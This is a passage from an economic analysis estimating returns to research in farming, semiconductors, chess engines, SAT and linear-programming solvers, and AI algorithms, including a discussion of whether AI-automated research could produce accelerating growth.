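The main objection to the crop estimates concerns timing. Breeders need years to develop a new variety, and farmers need more years to adopt it. Eventually pests, a changing climate or a better variety makes it obsolete. Alston and Pardey report that the two most widely used models of US farm research spread the effects of one year's spending over 35 and 50 years. Bloom and colleagues look only five years ahead and treat every gain as permanent.

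A long delay between research and higher yields does not bias the estimate of r if research has always grown at the same rate, because the research behind today's yields grew as fast as research is growing now. But a recent surge in research makes the estimate too low, and a slowdown makes it too high. The corn and soybean estimates are probably too low, since narrow research input rose 23-fold in forty years and farmers could not have seen the full benefit by 2009.

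For wheat, the delay has the opposite effect. Alston and Pardey compare three measures of US wheat-breeding research since about 1970, while over the past century yields grew by about 1% a year:

- The number of breeding scientists stayed at around 200, which would make the growth-rate ratio infinite.
- Yearly spending at constant prices rose from under $100 million to about $135 million, or roughly 1% a year, which would put r near one.
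- The "knowledge stock", a weighted total of past spending that allows for delays and obsolescence, rose from $22 million to $106 million, or about 3.4% a year, which gives an r of about 0.3.

The knowledge stock grew fastest because spending before 1970 had been much lower, and the effects of the later increase took decades to build up. Alston and Pardey consider it the best of the three measures, and it gives an r close to the 0.27 implied by Bloom and colleagues' broad definition.

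Alston and Pardey nevertheless conclude that there is no evidence of a persistent, long-run decline in research productivity. They can do so because they define the term differently. In the standard agricultural model,

farm productivity = constant × K^ε

where K is the knowledge stock and ε (epsilon) is a fixed elasticity. Research productivity is constant, in their sense, if each dollar of research adds as much to K as it used to. But if research input had been twice as large at every date, K would also have been twice as large, and farm productivity would have been 2^ε times as large. That is how r is defined, so ε plays the same role as r. A dollar can therefore keep adding the same amount to the knowledge stock even if r is far below one.

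The models differ in what happens when research stops growing. In the Jones equation, a constant research staff still improves the technology, but in the agricultural models, old knowledge wears out. A constant flow of research therefore eventually only replaces what is lost, and productivity stops rising.

In *Unpacking the Agricultural Black Box*, Pardey and Alston (2024) find that US farm productivity growth surged in the mid-twentieth century and then slowed substantially, about twenty years after the same pattern in industry. They examine three possible causes: changes in the growth of the knowledge stock, a wave of progress from clusters of major inventions, and a reorganisation of farming that is now largely complete. If the knowledge stock grew more slowly, productivity growth would have fallen even with r unchanged. If reorganisation produced part of the earlier surge, estimates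 that attribute all of it to research are too high. Virginia Tech's *Global farm productivity growth stalls, raising risks for food and markets* (2025) reports that growth has also stalled worldwide.

### Maintenance, other traits and regulation

Some farm research only keeps yields from falling. Pests and diseases evolve to overcome resistant varieties. Alston and Pardey also cite Olmstead and Rhode's finding that American wheat growers needed a stream of new varieties just to sustain yields as they moved north and west. Yield growth therefore understates what researchers achieved, which makes the estimate of r too low.

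The size of this bias depends on how fast yields would fall without research. If corn yields would otherwise drop by 1% a year, researchers have in effect raised them by 2.4% a year instead of 1.4%, and the growth-rate ratio under the narrow definition rises from 0.18 to 0.31. The ratio would reach one only if yields fell by more than 6% a year without research, which would halve them in about eleven years. Under the broad definition, they would have to fall by 2.8% a year. Maintenance could plausibly double the estimate for corn, but it would have to be very large to bring r up to one.

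Breeders also work on traits other than yield, such as the qualities millers and other buyers want, and on matching varieties to local conditions. Alston and Pardey estimate that the number of new wheat varieties reaching US farms rose from about eight a year in the mid-1950s to about 70 a year by the mid-2010s. New varieties per dollar of knowledge stock fell until the early 1990s, levelled off, and rose after 2000. If a growing share of research goes to traits that yields do not reflect, the research aimed at yield has grown more slowly than the total, and r is again too low. Bloom and colleagues list a shift away from yield per acre as a possible problem with their interpretation. However, a count of varieties has the same weakness as a count of patents, because a new variety may be only slightly better than the one it replaces.

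Other errors make r too high. Some of the growth in yields came from fertiliser and better farm management, which the narrow definition of research leaves out. Fuglie cites an estimate that public research accounts for about half of US agricultural growth since 1950. If only half the growth in corn yields came from the research that Bloom and colleagues count, the growth-rate ratio would halve, cancelling the effect of a 1% annual loss to pests and climate.

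When regulators require larger drug trials, companies spend more on each new drug without looking for more drugs, so measured research input grows too fast and r comes out too low. If these requirements raised the cost of a given search for drugs by 2% a year relative to wages, drug research productivity would have fallen by 1.5% a year, not the measured 3.5%. To explain the whole measured fall since 1970, the requirements would have had to make each drug about five times as expensive. The estimates of r for heart disease are probably too high, because deaths fell partly through changes such as less smoking, which kept some people from developing the disease but owe little to the clinical trials that Bloom and colleagues count.

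## Computer chips and Moore's law

Computer chips are the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find, but the figures for chips also imply returns to research far above one. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted that electronic circuits would keep getting smaller and cheaper. Moore's law, in its most familiar form, is the observation that the number of transistors (electronic switches) on a processor chip doubles about every two years.

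### Eighteen times as many researchers

To measure the research behind this trend, Bloom and colleagues added up the R&D spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment from around the world. They included firms that later faded, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Leaving these out would understate early research and overstate its growth, since Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the total in 1971.

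Conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba do many kinds of research, so the study counts only part of their spending, based on the share of their patents that concern semiconductors. It then divides the total by average graduate earnings, as in the estimates for crops and the whole economy.

Bloom and colleagues find that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took over 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Because they assume the pace of progress was constant over those 43 years, they infer that research productivity fell by the same factor, or 6.8% a year.

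### Returns of about five

An input that grows by 6.8% a year doubles every 10.3 years. The growth-rate ratio is therefore

r = 35% / 6.8% = 10.3 years / 2 years ≈ 5

(The 35% is a continuously compounded rate. Measured from one year to the next, doubling every two years is a rise of 41%. Doubling times avoid the confusion.)

Between 1971 and 2014, research input doubled about four times, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. At an r of 5, permanently doubling research would eventually put 32 times as many transistors on a chip. Doubling the transistor count takes about 15% more research, whereas doubling corn yields takes nearly 150 times as much.

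The 18-fold fall in research productivity looks less severe beside the progress made in the same period. Transistor counts rose about three-million-fold.

### Why progress in chips did not explode

An r of 5 leads to explosive growth only if the technology supplies its own researchers. Better chips helped engineers design the next ones, because engineers use computers to lay out and test circuits. But people still did most of the research, and doubling the number of transistors on a chip did not double the number of engineers.

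The measured β of 0.2 already includes the effect of this help. If faster computers made each engineer more productive, they slowed the fall in research productivity, which still fell 18-fold. For a constant staff to have kept up with Moore's law, better chips would have had to make each engineer 18 times as productive, on top of the help they actually gave.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) generalize the condition λ + φ > 1 by replacing λ with the strength of any loop that adds to research input. They describe φ as "well below 1" in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, but its value varies widely, from −6.2 for corn to 0.8 for transistors. For transistors, an additional loop with a strength of just over 0.2 would have met the condition. With λ = 1, that means each doubling of the transistor count would have had to add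 about 15% to the effective research force.

AI could provide such a loop. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes one in which AI takes over the research and design work at companies such as NVIDIA (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes the manufacturing equipment). Forethought expects AI to automate software research first. Better software also takes effect sooner, because a better chip must be manufactured and installed before it can contribute to research.

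The speed of the acceleration would also depend on λ, which cannot be determined from the chip data. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a λ of about 0.4 for research labour, taken from a study of a chess program, where the data are much better. If r were 5, AI did all the research, and each doubling of the technology doubled the research force, each doubling would take 80% as long as the last with a λ of 0.4, or 57% as long with a λ of 1.

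### Other ways to count the research

Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculation with several measures of research input. The last column of the table gives r, which is each doubling time divided by two years.

| Research counted | Rise, 1971–2014 | Doubling time | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 10.3 years | 5.2 |
| All firms' spending, weighted by the semiconductor share of their patents | 8-fold | 14.5 years | 7.3 |
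| The same, with conglomerates and makers of memory and other specialised chips at half weight | 11-fold | 12.3 years | 6.2 |
| Main estimate, with the same firms at half weight | 26-fold | 9.1 years | 4.6 |
| Intel alone, weighted by patents | 347-fold | 5.1 years | 2.6 |
| Intel and AMD, weighted by patents | 352-fold | 5.1 years | 2.6 |

In a January 2017 draft, Bloom and colleagues put the rise at more than 75-fold, which would make r about 3.5. Even the figures for Intel give an r well above one, though they are the least informative, because Intel was a very small part of the industry in 1971 and much of its later growth came as it overtook other firms.

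Guzey and colleagues argue that a few more corrections could make the whole increase disappear. They begin with the 8-fold rise in the table and then make three assumptions:

- Chip firms now also work on solar cells, sensors and other devices. If this halves the share of semiconductor research that is relevant to Moore's law, the rise is 4-fold.
- Talented engineers may have left for software. If the typical chip researcher fell from the 99.75th percentile of ability to the 99.25th and so had a quarter as many ideas, effective research did not rise at all.
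- Firms have become older and more bureaucratic. If that makes it twice as hard to find ideas and put them into production, effective research has halved.

Guzey and colleagues present this as a hypothetical exercise and say it is implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed constant. In their September 2021 reply, Bloom and colleagues ask whether anyone really believes that the effective number of researchers working on Moore's law worldwide, adjusted for quality, was the same in 1975 and 2005.

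The assumption about talent makes the largest difference, and it is little more than a guess. It relies on studies of mathematically gifted young people, in which those in the top 0.25% of ability were about six times as likely to get a patent as those just inside the top 1%. Ekerdt and Wu estimated that the average ability of American researchers as a whole roughly halved, a much smaller fall than the assumption implies.

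All these corrections raise r, however, because they imply that less research produced the same chips. A 4-fold rise in research would make r about 11, and with no rise the growth-rate ratio would be infinite. The objection therefore weakens the claim that ideas are getting harder to find but strengthens the case that r exceeds one for chips.

Guzey and colleagues' objection about the definition of an idea makes a far larger difference here than it did for crops. The industry was adding transistors over a million times as fast in 2014 as in 1971. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold. The choice of definition still does not affect r. A φ of 0.8 already implies an increase of about this size, because a million to the power 0.8 is about 63,000.

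Some errors would make r too high. Bloom and colleagues note that discoveries in other fields, such as materials science, may have improved chips. Their conclusion would still hold, because without this help research productivity would have fallen even further. But the help makes chip research look more fruitful than it was. To bring r down to one, total research input, including this outside work, would have had to double every two years, as transistor counts did, which is a three-million-fold rise in 43 years.

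### Other measures of progress

More transistors do not always make a computer faster. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, finds that improvements in microprocessor speed slowed sharply after 2000. The cost of manufacturing a transistor is probably the closest available measure of the industry's productivity. *Measuring Moore's Law* reports that this cost fell by 20 to 30% a year while Moore's law held. William Nordhaus's *The Progress of Computing* finds that computer power grew by close to 50% a year between 1940 and 2002.

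Most AI systems now run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers chips released from the mid-2000s to 2025. Speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is precise enough for much AI work, doubled every 1.43 years, partly because NVIDIA added circuits for multiplying matrices. Speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists often need, improved more slowly, as did memory.

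Release prices also doubled about every five years, so 16-bit performance per dollar doubled only about every two years. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* covers 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021 and finds that performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, or every 2.07 years for the GPUs that AI researchers typically used.

The next table shows how much r depends on the measure of progress. Its values assume that research input always doubled every 10.3 years, although Bloom and colleagues measured this rate only for 1971 to 2014.

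| Measure of progress | Period | Doubling time | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 2 years | 5.2 |
| Transistors per dollar of manufacturing cost | While Moore's law held | 1.9–3.1 years | 3.3–5.3 |
| Computer power | 1940–2002 | 1.7 years | 6.0 |
| GPU performance per dollar | 2006–2021 | 2.5 years | 4.1 |
| NVIDIA GPU speed, 16-bit | Mid-2000s–2025 | 1.43 years | 7.2 |
| NVIDIA GPU speed, 64-bit | Mid-2000s–2025 | 2.05–3.79 years | 2.7–5.0 |
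| NVIDIA GPU memory size and bandwidth | Mid-2000s–2025 | 3.3–3.4 years | 3.0–3.1 |

Performance per dollar is the most useful of these measures for automated research. When it doubles, a laboratory with a fixed hardware budget can run roughly twice as many copies of an AI system, so the threshold for r is close to one. Slow memory can still limit performance, since a fast processor has to wait for data.

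Measuring progress in money gives much lower returns, because customers do not pay twice as much for a chip with twice as many transistors. Bloom and colleagues also studied listed US companies in all industries over three decades, measuring progress by growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker. Their values of β, between 0.9 and 1.8, imply an r between about 0.6 and 1.1.

### Have the returns fallen?

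Slower progress in chips would not by itself mean that r had fallen, because growth in research input might also have slowed. *Eroom's law strikes again*, an essay on the Soft Machines blog, attributes much of the recent slowdown in computing power to the unsustainable growth in research that Moore's law required.

Growth in performance per dollar has not slowed in the most recent data. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* compares the computing power of all the AI chips sold in each quarter with what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, average performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year, or doubled every 1.7 years (uncertainty range 1.4 to 2.3 years). Nearly all of the improvement came after mid-2024, as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, so the trend depends heavily on one change of product.

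These figures also reflect more than technical progress, because they use each chip's theoretical peak speed and prices that include NVIDIA's high profit margins, which can change without any research. Over a longer period, NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but is roughly 200 times as powerful. Its performance per dollar is about 37 times as high, which is also a doubling about every 1.7 years.

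The growth of research input is harder to measure. *GATE* estimates worldwide spending on hardware research at about $100 billion a year, extrapolating from 2022 figures for a few large companies, including $17.5 billion at Intel and $5.3 billion at NVIDIA. The true total could be ten times higher or lower, and one year's figure is not enough to calculate a growth rate.

Spending figures help to rule out a very large fall in r before the AI boom. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021, so r would have been as low as one only if research had doubled equally fast, a 64-fold rise in 15 years. If spending on hardware research had reached $100 billion a year by the end of that period, it would have started at less than $2 billion a year worldwide, about a tenth of what Intel alone spent in 2022. An r of two is harder to exclude, since research would have needed to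 double only every five years.

The range of possible growth-rate ratios has been much wider since 2023. Quarterly spending on AI chips rose from under $4 billion to about $60 billion in less than three years, according to Epoch AI's data. The ratio would be only about 0.4 if research had grown as fast as this spending, and about 6 if research had continued to double every 10.3 years. Research has probably grown at a rate between these two. Even an accurate ratio for these years would probably understate r, because researchers hired during the boom contributed little to the chips on sale in 2025.

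## Chess engines, solvers and the first software estimates

Running an old program and a new one on the same machine separates software progress from hardware progress. Grace (2013) gathered such comparisons in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* to help estimate how fast a future AI might improve its own algorithms. The six domains are logic problems, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation, and machine learning. The gains from better algorithms were typically 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware. Chess programs, for example, gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and hardware accounted for roughly half of that.

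Even on fixed hardware, software speeds up by different amounts on different problems. Grace examined competitions in Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Between 2007 and 2011, solving times fell by 9% a year for problems that initially took less than a second, and by 24% a year for those that took more than 100 seconds. The measured growth of the technology level therefore depends on which problems are included in the average.

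Grace did not calculate returns to research, because research input was too hard to measure. Even when one person wrote a chess program, it is unclear how much time they spent on it and how many of the ideas came from others. Erdil and colleagues addressed the problem in 2024, with data on research input for five kinds of software.

### Four ways to estimate the returns

The growth-rate ratio needs the least data, only the average growth rates of the technology and the research behind it. It fails when growth is uneven. Bloom and colleagues used a variant that compares research productivity at the beginning and end of a period. Erdil and colleagues advise against this variant, though they put its error for the US economy at only a few per cent.

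Linear regression can estimate λ and β separately. Taking logarithms turns the Jones equation into a straight-line relationship:

log g(A) = log θ − β · log A + λ · log E

Each period then supplies one data point, and the regression finds the values of β and λ that best fit the points. The method requires frequent measurements and a technology level that rises in every period, since zero and negative growth rates have no logarithm. It therefore can't be used on US productivity, which fell in some years. Longer periods would smooth out such falls, but research input would then change too much within each period for one average to represent it.

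Maximum likelihood can handle falls and sudden jumps in the data. The researcher adds random fluctuations to the Jones equation, then picks the values of λ and β that make the observed history most probable. This method makes the best use of plentiful data, but its estimates can be wrong if the researcher assumes the wrong form for the fluctuations. One could assume that all research done in a given month shares the same luck, or that each piece of research has its own. The formulas for these two assumptions differ in only one term, but Erdil and colleagues find that the choice between them substantially changes the estimates of λ, β and r.

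The fourth method, Bayesian updating, starts with a range of plausible values for the constants, called a prior, and gives more weight to the values that better predict the data. With a lot of data, it gives about the same answer as maximum likelihood. It also gives an answer with only one data point, but that answer depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can check whether the Jones equation fits.

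### Stockfish

Of the five kinds of software, only chess engines had enough data for maximum likelihood estimation. The data came from Stockfish, a free engine whose developers submit proposed changes to Fishtest, a network of computers that plays games to test whether each change helps. The project publishes the number of tests completed each day and the strength of successive versions.

Erdil and colleagues convert playing strength into equivalent computation. A version that is ΔE Elo points stronger counts as more efficient by a factor of

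exp(ΔE / 143)

so that about 99 points are worth one doubling of computing time. This gives 255 measurements of the technology level between 2013 and 2024. Research input is the number of tests per day, averaged over the previous month. Efficiency jumped in 2020, when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a small neural network. Under the usual bell-shaped fluctuations such a jump would be almost impossible, so the model uses a family of distributions that allows occasional large gains.

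| | Best fit | Standard error | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.39 | 0.08 | Twice as many tests speed up progress by 31% |
| β | 0.48 | 0.07 | Each doubling of efficiency slows progress by 28% |
| r | 0.83 | 0.15 | Permanently doubling tests eventually raises efficiency by 77% |

λ and β are much better determined here than in the US data, because the number of tests did not rise in step with efficiency. The evidence that research input matters at all is also stronger. If tests had no effect, chance would produce an apparent effect this large only 0.4% of the time, compared with 13% for the US economy. As a further check, Erdil and colleagues fitted the model to the first 80% of the data and used it to predict the rest. The later data were about 16 times as probable under this model as under one in which tests had no effect. They still regard the evidence as weaker than they would like,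 since a different specification could overturn it.

The estimated r of 0.83 is a little over one standard error below one, so the data do not settle whether the true value is above or below that threshold. The measure does at least use the right units, because it concerns the resources needed to run the program, not to train it. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives this estimate more weight than the other four because the data are better. It treats the estimate as weak evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration, provided that AI research resembles work on chess engines.

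The standard error leaves out uncertainty about the conversion from Elo to computation. A major contributor to Stockfish recommended the figure of 143, and r is inversely proportional to it. If a doubling of computing time were worth 82 points instead of 99, r would be exactly one. Grace reports a rule of thumb from chess forums of 60 points per doubling, which would make r about 1.4, although points on the rating lists of that time may not be comparable with points in Stockfish's own tests. The value of a doubling may also shrink as programs improve. Experiments in the 1970s found that searching one move deeper gained strong programs fewer points than weak ones. If the value does shrink, recent Elo gains are equivalent to more computation than the formula assumes, and the estimate of r is again too low.

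On the other hand, counting tests leaves out some of the research. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, uses neural networks trained on over 100 billion positions evaluated by another engine, Lc0, according to its announcement. The data end before that release, but the project has relied on trained networks since 2020. If the effort of producing them grew faster than the number of tests, total research input also grew faster than measured, and the estimate of r is too high.

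### Why the growth-rate ratio gives 2.4

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23% a year. The ratio of these growth rates is 2.4, almost three times the maximum-likelihood estimate. The difference matters because the ratio is well above the threshold and the maximum-likelihood estimate is below it.

The ratio equals r only once the growth rate of efficiency has settled at its long-run value, which is r times the growth rate of tests. With r at 0.83 that is 19% a year, far below the actual 55%. According to the Jones equation, the growth rate g(A) itself changes each year by

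λ · g(E) − β · g(A) = 0.39 × 23% − 0.48 × 55% ≈ −17%

With the fitted values, progress slowed by about 17% a year on average even though the number of tests was increasing. Stockfish was still benefiting from fast early improvement, and using the ratio means attributing all of that improvement to the growth in tests.

A small λ makes the problem last longer. Near the long-run value, the gap between the actual growth rate and the long-run one closes at a rate of λ · g(E), here 9% a year, so it takes nearly eight years to halve. With λ at one it would take three years. The data cover about eleven years, which is too short for the ratio to be reliable with a λ of 0.39. (This is also the source of the λ of about 0.4 that *GATE* applies to research on chips.)

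### Effort drawn to promising work

Maximum likelihood does not solve the problem of endogeneity in the Stockfish data. Erdil and colleagues treat the number of tests as unrelated to how promising chess programming was at the time, but people choose when to work on something. When neural networks opened up a new line of improvement, developers probably had more ideas to test. Tests and progress would then have risen together even if the extra tests had achieved nothing, and the estimate of λ would be too high.

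The estimate of λ could instead be too low. Developers who have run out of good ideas may test hundreds of small changes to find one that helps, so heavy testing would coincide with slow progress.

Either error could matter because r is so close to one. If β stays at 0.48, raising λ from 0.39 to 0.48 raises r to one, while reducing λ to 0.3 lowers it to 0.63.

The usual remedy is to find an instrument, something that changes the amount of research for reasons unrelated to how promising the field is. For example, if a company lent Fishtest a thousand machines for six months only because they were idle, any change in the speed of progress would show the effect of the extra tests. Erdil and colleagues could not find an instrument that had enough data and was convincingly unrelated to the field's promise, so they made no correction.

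This problem affects the growth-rate ratio even more, because using it means assuming that research caused the progress. Any two growing series give a positive ratio, even if neither affects the other. In computer vision, researchers moved into deep learning after it had begun to produce striking results, so progress caused part of the growth in their numbers.

### Four fields with one growth rate each

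For their other four estimates, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over a period of years. They measured research input by counting the people who had published papers on each subject, according to OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic work. They then used Bayesian updating to produce the estimates. The table's doubling times for the number of authors follow from its other columns.

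| Field and period | Efficiency doubled every | Authors doubled every | Growth-rate ratio | r, median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8.3 years | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) |

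All four medians are above one, but one is not quite the relevant threshold for computer vision and reinforcement learning, because those data concern the cost of training. The intervals are surprisingly narrow. The prior gave r a 90% chance of lying between 0.03 and 37.5, a more than thousandfold range, and a single growth rate reduced this to a threefold range for computer vision.

Most of that precision comes from assuming that the Jones equation holds. If it does, and growth has gone on for long enough, r must be close to the growth-rate ratio. The prior also treats steady exponential growth as the typical case, which further favours values of r near that ratio. The intervals are therefore narrowest where efficiency doubled most often, so their width is a poor guide to the quality of the data. Efficiency doubled about 13 times in computer vision, 10 in SAT solving, four in reinforcement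 learning and three in linear programming.

The intervals also leave out any uncertainty in the two growth rates. If the number of people improving the software grew twice as fast as the number of authors, r would be about half as large. If the ratio were too high by the same factor as for Stockfish, r would be about 0.5 in every field except SAT solving, where it would be 1.4.

The author counts are questionable. The count for linear programming covers everyone whose papers OpenAlex files under that subject, which presumably includes many people who use the method to plan deliveries or factory schedules and have never worked on a solver. It also misses programmers at companies, who often do not publish. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* lists recent entrants from Alibaba, Huawei and Lenovo, and reports that some of the new company-built solvers already rank among the best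 on standard benchmarks. In computer vision, the count includes only papers that also concern deep learning, a field that was tiny in 2012. A broader count would have grown more slowly and given a higher r.

### The evidence for SAT solvers

The estimate for SAT solvers is the only one whose whole interval lies above one, but its measure of progress is also the weakest. It comes from *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020), which compared two teams of solvers on 200 problems, with a limit of 900 seconds for each problem. One team had three solvers from 2016 to 2019 running on a 1999 computer, and the other had three solvers from 1996 to 2003 running on a 2019 computer.

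| | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, average number solved | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers, average number solved | 94 | 191 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, against 80 for the old solvers on the new computer. The two teams tied at 124 when a problem counted as solved if any member of the team solved it. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware, and warned that the result might not apply to other problems or solvers.

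The contest did not measure how many times faster the solvers had become, so Erdil and colleagues relied on the conclusion in the paper's abstract. They assumed that hardware efficiency doubled every two years, in line with Moore's law, and used the same doubling time for the solvers. Over twenty years, that is a thousandfold gain.

But Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, and the solvers in the contest did not run in parallel, so they could not use most of the extra transistors. The newer processor ran at only about six times the clock speed. It also did more work per tick, but a thousandfold difference in solving speed is implausible. *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch et al., 2022) found that better hardware made optimisation software about 20 times faster over nearly the same period. If SAT algorithms improved 20-fold in twenty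 years, their efficiency doubled every 4.6 years, and the growth-rate ratio falls from 4.2 to 1.8. The interval, scaled down in proportion, would run from about 0.6 to 3.0 and would no longer exclude values below one.

Grace puts the gains in SAT competitions at 5–15% a year, whereas doubling every two years would require 41% a year. With the same growth in authors, the 5–15% range gives a ratio between 0.6 and 1.7. Progress was faster on some problems, and performance on the harder randomly generated ones did double about every two years.

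Later work confirms that SAT solvers have kept improving but does not give a better estimate of the rate. For *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) collected winning solvers from SAT competitions going back to 1992, repaired their code and ran them all on the same hardware. On problem sets from six competitions, newer solvers consistently solved more problems than older ones. Most years brought small gains, with larger jumps every three to five years, such as when solvers began to simplify a formula before searching for a solution. The study measured how many problems each solver solved within a time limit, which does not convert directly into a speed-up.

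Biere and colleagues acknowledge that they all compete in the SAT competitions or help run them, and so have an interest in showing progress. Developers also tune their solvers on problems from earlier competitions. This tuning cannot explain the whole improvement, since the 2022 winner performed well on problems that nobody had seen during its development. But the gains do not extend to every use. In one study that Biere and colleagues cite, recent winners were no better than MiniSat, first released in 2003, on most families of a related optimisation problem.

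### Linear programming and whole numbers

The linear programming estimate has a firmer basis, because Koch and colleagues measured speed-ups directly. Linear programming finds the best value, such as the lowest cost of a delivery plan, subject to linear constraints. Over two decades, algorithms for it became about nine times faster, and algorithms for mixed-integer problems, in which some of the quantities must be whole numbers, became about 50 times faster. Koch and colleagues stress that the speed-ups vary enormously between problems, and that the averages considerably understate progress, because today's solvers take only seconds to solve many problems that earlier solvers could not solve.

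With the same growth in authors, the 50-fold gain would give a growth-rate ratio of 2.7 instead of 1.5. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on 1,892 mixed-integer problems, which would make the ratio almost nine. The chief executive of Gurobi, which sells such solvers, designed the benchmark and carried out the analysis, and Hernandez and Brown point out the incentive to show large gains. They also know of no related field with faster measured progress in this period, so solver progress is probably an extreme case.

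An average over twenty years can also hide a slowdown. In slides from 2017, Gurobi noted that linear programming algorithms had progressed little since 2004. If most of the ninefold gain came in the first few years while the number of authors kept rising, the growth-rate ratio overstates r, as it did for Stockfish.

More recently, linear programming has benefited from algorithms that run on GPUs. *On the Relationships among GPU-Accelerated First-Order Methods for Solving Linear Programming* (2025) compares several of them with Gurobi, and the results vary widely between problems. On one problem a GPU method took 3 seconds and Gurobi took 31 minutes, while on another the same method took 3.6 hours and Gurobi took 7 minutes. A single efficiency figure cannot describe this kind of progress, which is also partly hardware progress because the new methods owe much of their speed to the chips.

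Most gains in practical solvers still come from combining many small improvements. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes progress on mixed-integer problems as cumulative, with no single technique responsible. SAT solving advances similarly. Pollitt, Fleury and colleagues (2026) adapted several techniques from Kissat, a competition-winning solver, to another solver, CaDiCaL, and found in experiments that the changes helped.

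A theoretical advance does not necessarily make solvers faster. Theorists usually study performance on the hardest possible inputs as problems grow without limit, whereas the estimates of r concern performance on problems of practical size. These can differ greatly, and Fichte and colleagues observe that there is no good theoretical understanding of why SAT solvers perform as they do in practice. A new algorithm would raise measured efficiency, and so affect estimates of r, only if programmers could turn it into a solver that beats existing ones on problems of practical size.

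## How fast AI algorithms have improved

Estimating r for AI requires a rate of technical progress. Researchers usually measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which is how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same performance. If training a model of a given quality took 1,000 computer-days in 2020 and 100 in 2022, efficiency rose tenfold in two years. For language models, estimates of efficiency's doubling time range from about three to 18 months. The data are limited, and the estimates measure different things.

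### Fixed targets and fitted models

The simplest way to measure this progress is to choose a performance target and track the least computation needed to reach it each year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown) uses the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019, newer networks could match it with 1/44 of the training computation, so efficiency had doubled about every 15 months.

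This method needs few assumptions, but the answer can depend on a handful of models. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's survey of the evidence, gives an extreme example. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Estimating progress from these two models alone would give a fivefold gain a month, or more than 200 million-fold a year.

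The alternative is to fit one equation to many models, relating their performance to their size, training data and release date. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for image recognition in 2022. According to Tadepalli, they found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) covers 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, with performance measured by how well they predict text. The halving time for these models was 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

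A simplified version of the equation shows where such figures come from:

performance = constant + a · log(training data) + c · year

A year of progress improves performance by c, and so does adding c/a to the logarithm of the training data, so c/a is the rate of progress. But later models also had more data and computing power, which makes it hard to separate a from c, just as it was hard to separate λ from β in the US economy.

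The equation also treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this can bias the result. If the developers with the most data also have the best algorithms, the equation attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data and understates progress. However, the fitted value of a is only about 0.04, well below the values from experiments that vary the data and keep the algorithm fixed. As a first estimate, Whitfill suggests that the measured rate of progress may be about nine times too high, which would turn a halving time of 8.4 months into one of more than six years.

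Progress that slow is hard to reconcile with direct comparisons. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does much better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI infers gains of two- to fivefold a year from results like this.

### Estimates from recent models

AI benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, seldom stay useful for long because models soon answer nearly every question correctly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It rates models' capability and benchmarks' difficulty on the same scale. A model scores about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, and its expected score rises on easier benchmarks and falls on harder ones along an S-shaped curve.

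They then relate capability to training compute:

capability = k · log(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compare models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama models, since each generation used a single training recipe. The average k is 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

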